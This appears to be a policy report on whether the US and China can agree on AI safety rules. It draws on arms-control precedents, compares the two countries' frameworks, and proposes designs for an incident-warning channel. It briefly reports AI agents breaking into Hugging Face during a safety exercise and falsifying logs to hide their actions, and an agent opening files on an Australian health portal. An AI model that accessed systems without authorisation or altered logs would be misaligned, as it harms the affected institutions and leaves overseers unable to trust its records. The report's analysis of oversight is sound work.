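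The ban has survived as a norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, since no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. Enforcement is still weak. In 2022 Russia became the first state to use the complaint procedure at the Security Council, accusing the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

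### Cyberspace

The rules for cyberspace are the nearest precedent for AI, because they also concern software and because the rivals set up competing institutions. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure, attack one another's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. They should also answer requests for help and report software flaws responsibly. Russia had been asking the UN to take up the subject since 1998 and wanted a treaty. The United States preferred to apply existing law, with some restraints for peacetime, so voluntary norms gave each side part of what it wanted.

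The next group, with 25 experts, ended in June 2017 without a report. Its members disagreed about how international law applies online, particularly the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert said that accepting that these apply online would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations.

In 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies on the same subject. The vote was 119 to 46 for a Russian-backed working group open to all members and 138 to 12 for an American-backed group of 25 experts. Since the UN has 193 members, at least

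119 + 138 − 193 = 64

governments must have voted for both. The two groups reported within about two months of each other in 2021, and both endorsed the norms of 2015. Later that year the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution that left one working group. It continued to meet after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in July 2025 it agreed by consensus to hand over to a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, from 2026.

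The two cyber groups could merge because both belonged to the UN, worked on the same subject and included the United States, Russia and China. Pax Silica and WAICO would be harder to merge because they have different subjects and neither includes the other's founder.

Written agreement has done little to change how states behave. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House later put at more than 10 billion dollars. The American and British governments blame Russian military intelligence for both attacks. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had positioned themselves inside American energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a conflict. If they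 are right, the norm on infrastructure may not apply yet, since it covers intentional damage and does not clearly cover breaking in to prepare for it.

Nobody monitors compliance with the norms, and governments must infer who carried out an attack. When accused, Moscow and Beijing deny the attacks rather than defend them, which suggests that the norms have some influence on them, but denials are easy to make. Nobody can know how many attacks the norms prevented, either.

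In 2013 Washington and Moscow separately agreed to extend their nuclear risk reduction centres, offices that exchange missile notifications, to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The hotline delivered the warning, but Russia denied responsibility.

### The Moon

Space also has two rival groupings, but they formed after states had agreed on shared rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon or place nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower then knew which of them would reach the Moon first, so each had reason to stop the other from claiming it. The treaty also lets parties visit one another's bases on the Moon if they allow visits in return, though nobody has built one yet.

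The treaty has held so far. No state has claimed lunar territory, and none is known to have broken the ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit. But in April 2024, after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear device to destroy satellites, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that on 3 November Trump proclaimed a right of Americans to settle the solar system under American laws. The treaty lets states keep jurisdiction over their own people and equipment in space, so the proclamation is not necessarily a claim to territory, but it comes close to one.

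Most countries planning to return to the Moon have aligned with one of two projects. The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords in 2020, setting out non-binding principles on matters such as emergency assistance, releasing scientific data and avoiding interference with each other's activities. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* notes that the accords apply only to governments and their civil activities. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October, according to NASA.

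China and Russia are planning the International Lunar Research Station. The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, counts 16 countries, including the two founders, and two international organisations, according to Interfax's *К российско-китайскому проекту по созданию базы на Луне присоединились 14 стран* (2026). Guangming Online's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) says that 17 countries and organisations have joined. The two counts would match if the second leaves out China. The station's principles are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they conflict with the Accords.

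In July SpacePolicyOnline found that Senegal, Serbia and Thailand belonged to both the Artemis Accords and the International Lunar Research Station, the project led by China and Russia. Türkiye, which NASA welcomed as a signatory of the Accords on 31 August, may be a fourth. A Roscosmos official listed it as a partner in the station in 2024, but he also listed the United Arab Emirates, a founding signatory of the Accords that SpacePolicyOnline does not count as belonging to both.

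Three is close to what chance would produce. At that point the Accords had 69 signatories besides the United States, and the station seems to have had 11 partners besides China and Russia. Drawing both groups at random from the 190 other UN members would give an expected overlap of

69 × 11 ÷ 190 ≈ 4.

Washington has not objected. Mike Gold, who helped draft the Accords at NASA, described each signing by one of the station's partners as "a special victory". The United States can therefore compete with China for partners without demanding that they choose, and it could change its stricter policy on Pax Silica.

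### The cases compared

| Agreement | What rivals agreed | Why both wanted it | How they could check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link for emergencies | Fear of war by misunderstanding | Each sees whether the other answers | Still exists |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No claims to the Moon and no nuclear weapons in orbit | Neither knew who would get there first | Visits to lunar bases, so far unused | Has held |
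| NPT, 1968 | Most states must not acquire nuclear weapons | Both wanted to stop others | IAEA inspections of non-nuclear members | Nine nuclear-armed states; under strain |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Notice of nuclear accidents, warning-system scares and some launches | Fear that an accident would look like an attack | Satellites and radar for launches, nothing for false alarms | In force, but neither side volunteered two serious false alarms |
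| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Doubtful military value, and worry about their spread | No inspections | Soviet Union broke it in secret until about 1992 |
| Cyber norms, 2015 | Eleven voluntary norms | Each has vulnerable networks | No monitoring, and disputed attribution | Repeated breaches, though governments still endorse the text |

Among these agreements, the ones that held best had no inspectors at work, but a government could gain little by breaking them or would have been caught. The biological convention failed where a state could cheat in secret and thought the weapons were worth having. These six agreements are a small sample that leaves out failed attempts, such as the Baruch Plan, so they are weak evidence of how often rivals manage to agree at all.

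### How far AI resembles these cases

The 1971 agreement applies to AI better than the others. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital, the break-in could easily look like an attack by American intelligence, so Washington would have a strong reason to explain what happened. The US-China incident channel is based on this idea. AI still differs from the older cases in four important ways.

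Private companies build frontier models, whereas the American and Soviet governments owned every warhead that the 1971 agreement covered. A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, and it may have to rely on a company that would rather not report them. Governments could address this by following space law. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it, which is why private rockets need government licences. But companies' desire for secrecy could also obstruct an AI agreement, since protecting company secrets was one of the American reasons for rejecting inspections in the biological weapons talks.

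Software is also easily copied. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors can monitor them. AI models are more like cyber weapons. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools believed to come from the US National Security Agency. A month later the WannaCry malware, which the American government attributed to North Korea, used one of them to spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals. An NPT for AI could restrict access to chips and to models that companies keep on their own servers, but it could not recall an open-weight model after release. Copying matters less for a duty to report accidents, because that duty does not depend on who has the technology.

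AI also changes faster than diplomats work, as Kissinger and Allison pointed out. Arms control has faced this problem before. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on to put several warheads on individual missiles. The accidents agreement has remained more relevant because it covers events, such as a possible detonation, whatever the weapon. The biological convention bans agents by purpose, so it also covers germs unknown in 1972. But a purpose is harder to observe than a missile, and the Soviet Union exploited this by disguising its weapons programme as civilian research.

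Finally, the United States and China have no agreed unit for measuring AI. IAEA inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and they can weigh it. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the two countries have not agreed on any such figure. Even if they did, distillation and more efficient training methods could give a developer much of a larger model's ability with far less computation. This makes a numerical ceiling on AI unlikely for now.

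Rules on reporting need no ceiling, but they must define what has to be reported. The negotiators of 1971 could base their definition on a nuclear detonation, which both governments would recognise. Berkowitz found no comparable definition in what Washington and Beijing published in September, and one may be hard to write. AI agents constantly make small, harmless errors, and reporting all of them would overwhelm the channel. If only grave errors had to be reported, each government would have to judge which ones were grave, as it did in 1979 and 1983.

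## Do the two sides mean the same thing by AI safety?

Any definition of a grave AI incident would have to work in two languages, and the main Chinese word for the subject, *anquan*, has no exact English equivalent because it means both safety and security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that English speakers talk about safety when equipment might fail, as in aviation, and about security when they fear an attack, as at an airport.

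Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they choose differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the title of TC260-003, the standard that requires developers to screen training data for "illegal and negative" information, as "Basic Safety Requirements". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) calls the national standard that followed it the "Basic Security Requirements". TC260, the committee behind both standards, uses both words in the English version of its 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which has "safety" in the title and "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles.

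A joint promise to cooperate on AI *anquan* could therefore cover an agent that escapes its developer's control, a hacker who uses a model to rob a bank, or a chatbot that calls Taiwan a country. The two governments could easily sign such a promise and then disagree about what it meant. For example, they could disagree about which incidents to report through the incident channel. In September 2025 TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, sort incidents into ten categories taken from a general cybersecurity standard. These include network attacks and unlawful content, but an American official would be unlikely to expect an urgent call about unlawful content.

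Negotiators could avoid the word by listing the events they mean, and Chinese has precise terms for some of these, such as *shikong*, loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration avoids the word "safety", and in June 2025 it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Security" may now be the easier translation in Washington, although American officials who use it often mean security against China. Whether the two governments worry about the same events matters more than which word they use.

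### What the Chinese texts cover

The fullest official Chinese statement is the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released in September 2025. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find much in it that a Western safety researcher would recognise. The drafters fear that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and want developers to keep such material out of training data. To prevent loss of control, they want people to make the final decisions and suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. They also grade risks on a five-level scale by where a system is used, how intelligent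 it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including job losses and politically sensitive content, without ranking them. The Chinese word *anquan* covers national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, and Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework guards all three, according to China Daily (2025).

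The framework is advisory, and China's binding rules are much narrower. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion have had to register it and pass an assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues list what these companies must show, starting with respect for "core socialist values". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the national standard behind these assessments, which took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of those values at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped to draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 draft of TC260's generative AI standard mentioned chemical and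 biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

China Media Project uses this evidence to argue against Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging. In their study of the new framework, published a few months later, Sheehan and Singer accept that control of political content has driven China's binding rules, and they do not expect that to change. So the disagreement is mainly about whether the advice on weapons and loss of control will also become binding. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn advice into rules much faster than the United States does. But the first standards to come out of the original framework were about labelling AI-generated content, which suggests that content is still the priority.

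A third text comes from outside the government. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for companies to adopt. Its yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and its red lines are unacceptable outcomes, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain. A developer whose model crosses a red line may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. The idea of a yellow line is partly American in origin, because an earlier paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), presents it as a complement to Anthropic's policy of adding safeguards as models become more capable.

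### What the American texts cover

The main federal text on frontier models is newer and covers less. Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) invites developers to give government testers early access to their most capable models, and gives agencies 60 days to design the scheme. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and cyber defence, decides which models qualify after classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

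Developers can decline, and Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness. The final order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. It does not use the word "safety" or mention biological weapons or loss of control.

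Other American texts do address catastrophic risks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for government tests of frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developer's control. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. But these reports go to state officials, so the federal government, which would have to use the incident channel, may not receive them directly.

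### Measuring the overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure how far the two countries agree. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards and company white papers. They read these in the original languages and marked 430 passages about a risk or a way of governing AI, which they sorted with a scheme adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy. Two of the authors then independently judged the overlap on each topic and settled differences by discussion.

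| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
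| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosing information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two sides overlap most on ordinary product quality, which gives rivals little to quarrel over. Dangerous capabilities, the category that includes weapons, got only a moderate grade for overlap, mostly because the two sides frame the problem differently. When a Chinese government think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, it treated the answers as forbidden content, grouped with gambling and pornography. The Biden administration asked how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. A model that repeats a textbook could fail the first kind of test but pass the second, which could still catch a model that guides a novice through the difficult steps.

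Siddiqui and colleagues chose not to calculate a formal measure of how consistently they coded the documents, and the American half of their study is now out of date. That half relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. A repeat of the study today would probably find that Chinese advice had moved closer to the 2024 American position and that the federal government had moved away from it. The two sides nearly reversed positions on persuasion. In 2024 the study found much more concern about manipulative AI in American documents than in Chinese ones. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its safety policy, and the Shanghai laboratory began to test for it.

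Newer comparisons report more agreement but measure less. Zhang and colleagues compare Chinese rules with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and with the two state laws. They see growing convergence on one tool, the frontier safety policy, in which a developer promises in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous capability. They want China to make such policies compulsory, which implies that it does not yet require them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, says governments on both sides worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It adds that governments are converging on a regulatory threshold of about 10²⁶ training operations, and attributes a tier near that figure to TC260. But computing power is not among the three criteria that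 SESEC gives for TC260's grades.

### What scientists have signed

Scientists from both countries have agreed on far stronger language than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, have produced joint statements since 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes one that says unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories of the first statement wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval, helping make weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving regulators.

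The 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is more modest. It sets out what researchers should study: how to measure a system's risks, how to build systems that people can trust, and how to monitor and correct them after release. Its contributors included researchers from American companies and Chinese universities. Rivals can agree on a research agenda more easily than on red lines because an agenda doesn't limit what anyone may build.

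Some of the Chinese signatories have access to their government, though no signatory on either side can commit one. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, signed a statement in 2024 asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. The Carnegie Endowment names both among the people behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which grew out of the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Five months after the statement, AI security incidents appeared in China's national emergency plan alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The scientists may have contributed to that change, but the timing alone cannot show that they did. Some scientists who work on AI safety also work on content control. According to China Media Project, two who had written a paper on international AI safety with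 Sheehan and Singer contributed to the standard that puts socialist values first.

### Where the texts part

On paper, both countries recognise that AI could help people build biological weapons or attack computer systems, and that it could escape human control. Both also accept some form of testing before release. They differ over political content, open-weight models and the purpose of development.

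Political content is the clearest difference. Developers in China have no general right to publish a model that contradicts the Party, and American law has no equivalent to China's list of forbidden answers. In July 2025 Trump did order federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". But that order applies to government purchases, while the Chinese rules apply to every public chatbot.

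Open-weight models raise a more practical difficulty. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts the organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026. All twelve in China had released the weights of at least one such model, compared with two of the six in the United States. The lead author works for Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and benefits from them, but others can check the count. The US government has no general objection to open weights, and its 2025 Action Plan encouraged American companies to release them. But most leading American models are closed. A developer cannot recall published weights to fix a fault, so testing before release matters more in China. TC260's drafters warned in 2025 that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The only remedy they offered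 was better assessment of security flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

Both governments say they put development first, but for different reasons. In its first framework, TC260 tells readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and Trump began his June order by refusing to "stifle" it. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI’s Great Power Paradox*, Emmie Hine contrasts the American aim of technological dominance with China's attempt to balance growth against social stability. China also presents its development goals as help for poorer countries, as in its Global AI Governance Action Plan. In talks, each side can therefore treat the other's idea of development as a safety problem. Washington can say that cheap Chinese models spread dangerous capabilities, and Beijing can say that American chip controls leave other countries exposed.

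### What developers do

Agreeing to a text requires little sacrifice until a developer has to delay or withhold a product because of it. The best test of how far the two countries agree is therefore what companies do when safety would hurt their business.

Chinese companies clearly follow the rules on content. China Media Project asked three approved models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models responded only with praise for the government's efforts. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* expresses doubt that companies rushing to develop new models will follow every detail of the sampling and labelling rules, but they cannot launch a public chatbot in China without registering it.

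There is less evidence of testing for dangerous capabilities. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before release, and five more signed an updated pledge in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it has not published the results. A government-affiliated institute examined fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high-risk.

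The Shanghai laboratory also published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested models in seven areas of risk and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed the one for cyberattacks. These results gave no developer a reason to hold a model back. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report under the same title in February and included tests for deception and self-replication.

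The best evidence that a Chinese developer will give something up for safety is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the company cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own servers and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, so this is partly the company's own account. Z.AI may also have earned money by selling access while it held back the weights, but it did delay a release it could not have reversed.

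Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, go further than TC260. They argue that a capability safe enough for a closed model can be too dangerous for an open one, because other people can undo the open model's training to refuse harmful requests. With the largest models this takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but once one team has done it, ordinary users can download the altered version. They recommend removing hazardous material from the training data, since a model cannot easily acquire that knowledge later. They leave out loss of control, which comes first in TC260's list of principles for trustworthy AI, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than a closed release would.

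American developers have published more about dangerous capabilities. The leading companies describe their tests for these capabilities in reports on their models and explain what results would make them add safeguards. Testing does not prevent accidents and can cause them, as when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The government has been less consistent than its June order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it and ruled out compulsory approval, officials citing national security ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two best models.

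The objection that agreement is easy therefore applies most strongly to the two governments. A Chinese company that skipped the political questions could not legally launch its chatbot, while one that skipped tests for biological weapons would break, at most, a promise to an industry body. An American company can refuse to show its model to federal testers without breaking any federal rule, although California can fine it for ignoring its own published safety plan.

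## Which safety rules could hold between rivals

Nobody can make the United States and China keep a safety rule the way Beijing can make Chinese companies follow its content rules. A rule between the two governments will last only while each does better by keeping it than by breaking it. A simple game-theory model shows when that is likely.

### A two-bloc game

This game uses invented payoffs for illustration. Two blocs, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI cautiously or fast. A fast bloc gains ground on a cautious one, but its speed risks an accident that would harm both. Let x be each bloc's expected loss from one fast bloc, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. If both blocs are fast, each expects to lose 2x. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

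| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1 − x, 4 − x |
| A is fast | 4 − x, 1 − x | 2 − 2x, 2 − 2x |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 for caution and 4 − x for speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 − x for caution and 2 − 2x for speed. In both cases, A does better with caution when x is above 1 and with speed when x is below 1, and the same is true for B. When the danger is great enough that x is above 1, both blocs choose caution and need no treaty. When x is below 1, both race and get 2 − 2x each, although both would prefer the 3 that joint caution brings. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Li Yan described.

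Rivals can sometimes escape it because they have to go on dealing with each other. Suppose that x is 0.5, and that each bloc stays cautious until it catches the other cheating, after which both race for good. Caution pays 3 in every period. A cheat gets 3.5 in each period until the other bloc notices, and 1 in each period afterwards. Let k be the number of periods before detection, and d the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one. Averaged over time with those weights, cheating is worth 3.5 × (1 − dᵏ) + 1 × dᵏ. Caution is at least as good when

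3 ≥ 3.5 − 2.5dᵏ, which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 0.2.

A patient government, with d at 0.9, will keep the deal even if detection takes 15 periods, since 0.9¹⁵ is about 0.206 and 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.185. With d at 0.5, detection can take no more than 2 periods. For other values of x below 1, the condition is dᵏ ≥ (1 − x) ÷ (2 + x), which gives these limits:

| Expected loss x | Longest delay when d = 0.9 | Longest delay when d = 0.5 |
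|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 periods | 1 period |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 4 |

The more dangerous the technology, the longer inspectors can take to detect violations without the rules breaking down. Patience among leaders helps even more. A leader who will soon leave office, or who expects the other side's next leader to abandon the deal, gives little weight to its future benefits, so rules that depend on slow detection will not hold for long.

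Nobody knows x, and the two governments may estimate it differently. Suppose Beijing puts it at 1.2 and Washington at 0.3. China would then be cautious whatever the United States did, and the United States would get 3.7 by racing alone, more than the 3 it would get from a deal. A visibly frightened government has little to bargain with, which may be one reason neither side wants to sound more worried than the other.

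Two other papers disagree with this game, one more hopeful about cooperation and the other less. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers caution if it expects caution from the other and speed if it expects speed. The game above excludes that case because it treats the second fast bloc as at least as dangerous as the first. If one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster, the harm from the first fast bloc might be more than 1 and the second might add less than 1, which would make the game a trust dilemma. Inspections would then reassure governments that already want to cooperate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that repetition can't sustain cooperation on AI because the conditions that normally allow it to do so are missing.

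One of those conditions is that a victim can still retaliate. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) raises the concern that a single breach might give the cheat so much power that retaliation becomes impossible. The threat to end cooperation would then deter no one, and a rule would hold only if x were above 1 or the other side could stop the cheat in time.

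How well a rule will hold depends on what a government gains by breaking it alone and how soon its rival would find out. Six rules now under discussion differ a good deal on both.

| Rule | Gain from breaking it alone | How the other side could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | Avoids embarrassment and hides a weakness | Victims notice many break-ins, but nobody abroad sees a near miss |
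| Keep people in control of nuclear launches | Very little | Hardly at all |
| Keep people in control of other military decisions | Speed in battle | Hardly at all |
| Keep dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Sales and influence abroad | At once if a developer publishes a model, slowly or never if thieves copy one |
| Test models before release | A few weeks' head start | Outsiders can test open-weight models, but must take a company's word on closed ones |
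| Slow development | Possibly a decisive lead | Counting chips and inspecting data centres |

### Checking without giving secrets away

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules (professional bodies, states or an international organisation) and by whether the rules cover its development, spread or use. For military AI, they think only four arrangements might work: a club of leading states that keeps the technology from everyone else, limits on development that others can verify, an international body with a monopoly, or domination by one actor. They say it is too early to tell which of the first three is most feasible.

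They are most critical of verifiable limits. They list arms control treaties going back to 1868 and find no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. In their view, the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't count because its main signatories had nuclear weapons and thought biological weapons added little. The Outer Space Treaty limited what states could put in orbit but not what they could develop.

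They also ask whether states could detect a breach and disrupt the offending programme before it gained a decisive advantage. Taking two years to do so might be soon enough if the cheat needed five years to gain that advantage, but too late if it needed six months. They recommend crude limits, such as a ban on all computing above a certain scale, because inspectors take longer when they have to separate good uses from bad ones.

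*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of joint safety research against four dangers to the countries taking part. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than the country itself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance at sabotage. Verification methods and shared protocols looked safest, while shared infrastructure and joint evaluation of models looked riskier.

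Some precedents for safety rules between rivals come from the Cold War and the years just after it. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods of verifying limits on nuclear tests. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing a training run used without revealing anything else about the model.

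Inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security as well as its chips, and a government that helps build the checking equipment could hide a backdoor in it to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. They acknowledge that methods of verifying computing are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Their study shows that rivals could safely do the research together, but letting in each other's inspectors would be a much bigger step.

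### Warning each other of incidents

In September, the US and Chinese governments each promised an incident channel, but neither promise, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defines an incident. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the channel was for prompt warnings of "serious" incidents, which still leaves the two sides to decide what is serious.

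Each government has reason to report accidents that its rival might mistake for an attack, but almost none to report near misses at home.

Paul Triolo, the technology specialist who thinks a channel could survive tense periods, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and find technical staff to run the system.

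Neither country has got far with the first step. Delo reports that American bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. The agreement that AI companies signed with the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to tell a regulator. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. In China, many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's records.

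Proposals for the threshold vary widely. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. GCSP proposes a deadline of about 72 hours and a list that includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and "behaviors outside intended limits". The last item is far too broad, since it would cover a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file.

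### One warning, worked through

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government health data portal. VOA says that Australia disclosed the breach later, but does not date the moments at which OpenAI, the American government and the Australian government each learned of it. A warning rule would have to govern exactly those moments, so it helps to separate them:

1. The agent opens the files.
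2. Someone at OpenAI notices.
3. OpenAI tells the American government.
4. The American government tells the country affected.

In June, no general rule required the news to pass from the second step to the fourth. No federal law required OpenAI to report to Washington. California's 24-hour reporting deadline applies only to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which opening files would probably not create. The US-China channel did not yet exist, and it would not have helped a third country. Washington and Canberra are close allies, so officials could have phoned one another regardless of the rules.

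Suppose instead that the same agent had opened the same kind of files on a Chinese health ministry server, and that the channel was running.

| Threshold | Would it have triggered a warning to Beijing? |
|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not, unless the portal stopped working |
| Behaviour outside intended limits (GCSP) | Yes, along with a great many trivial errors |
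| A possible risk of war, as in the 1971 accidents agreement | Probably not |

The harm threshold is wrong for this case. Chinese investigators who found an American program reading medical records would suspect espionage, and the absence of damage would make them more suspicious, because spies try to avoid causing damage. A better threshold would require the developer's government to give notice whenever an agent entered a government, health, energy, financial or military network in the other country without permission, whether or not it did damage.

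A 72-hour limit for warning Beijing is tight but possible. OpenAI would have to tell Washington within about a day of noticing the breach, leaving officials two days to check the facts and draft a message. The message could be short: which network the agent entered and when, whether anyone has stopped it, whether it copied any files, and whom to call. If the agent were still active, or near a nuclear or military system, officials should warn Beijing at once. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks incidents near nuclear or military systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

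The time limit starts when OpenAI notices an incident, so the rule would reward a company for not looking very hard. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their actions. Companies would therefore need to keep copies of their logs where their agents could not alter them.

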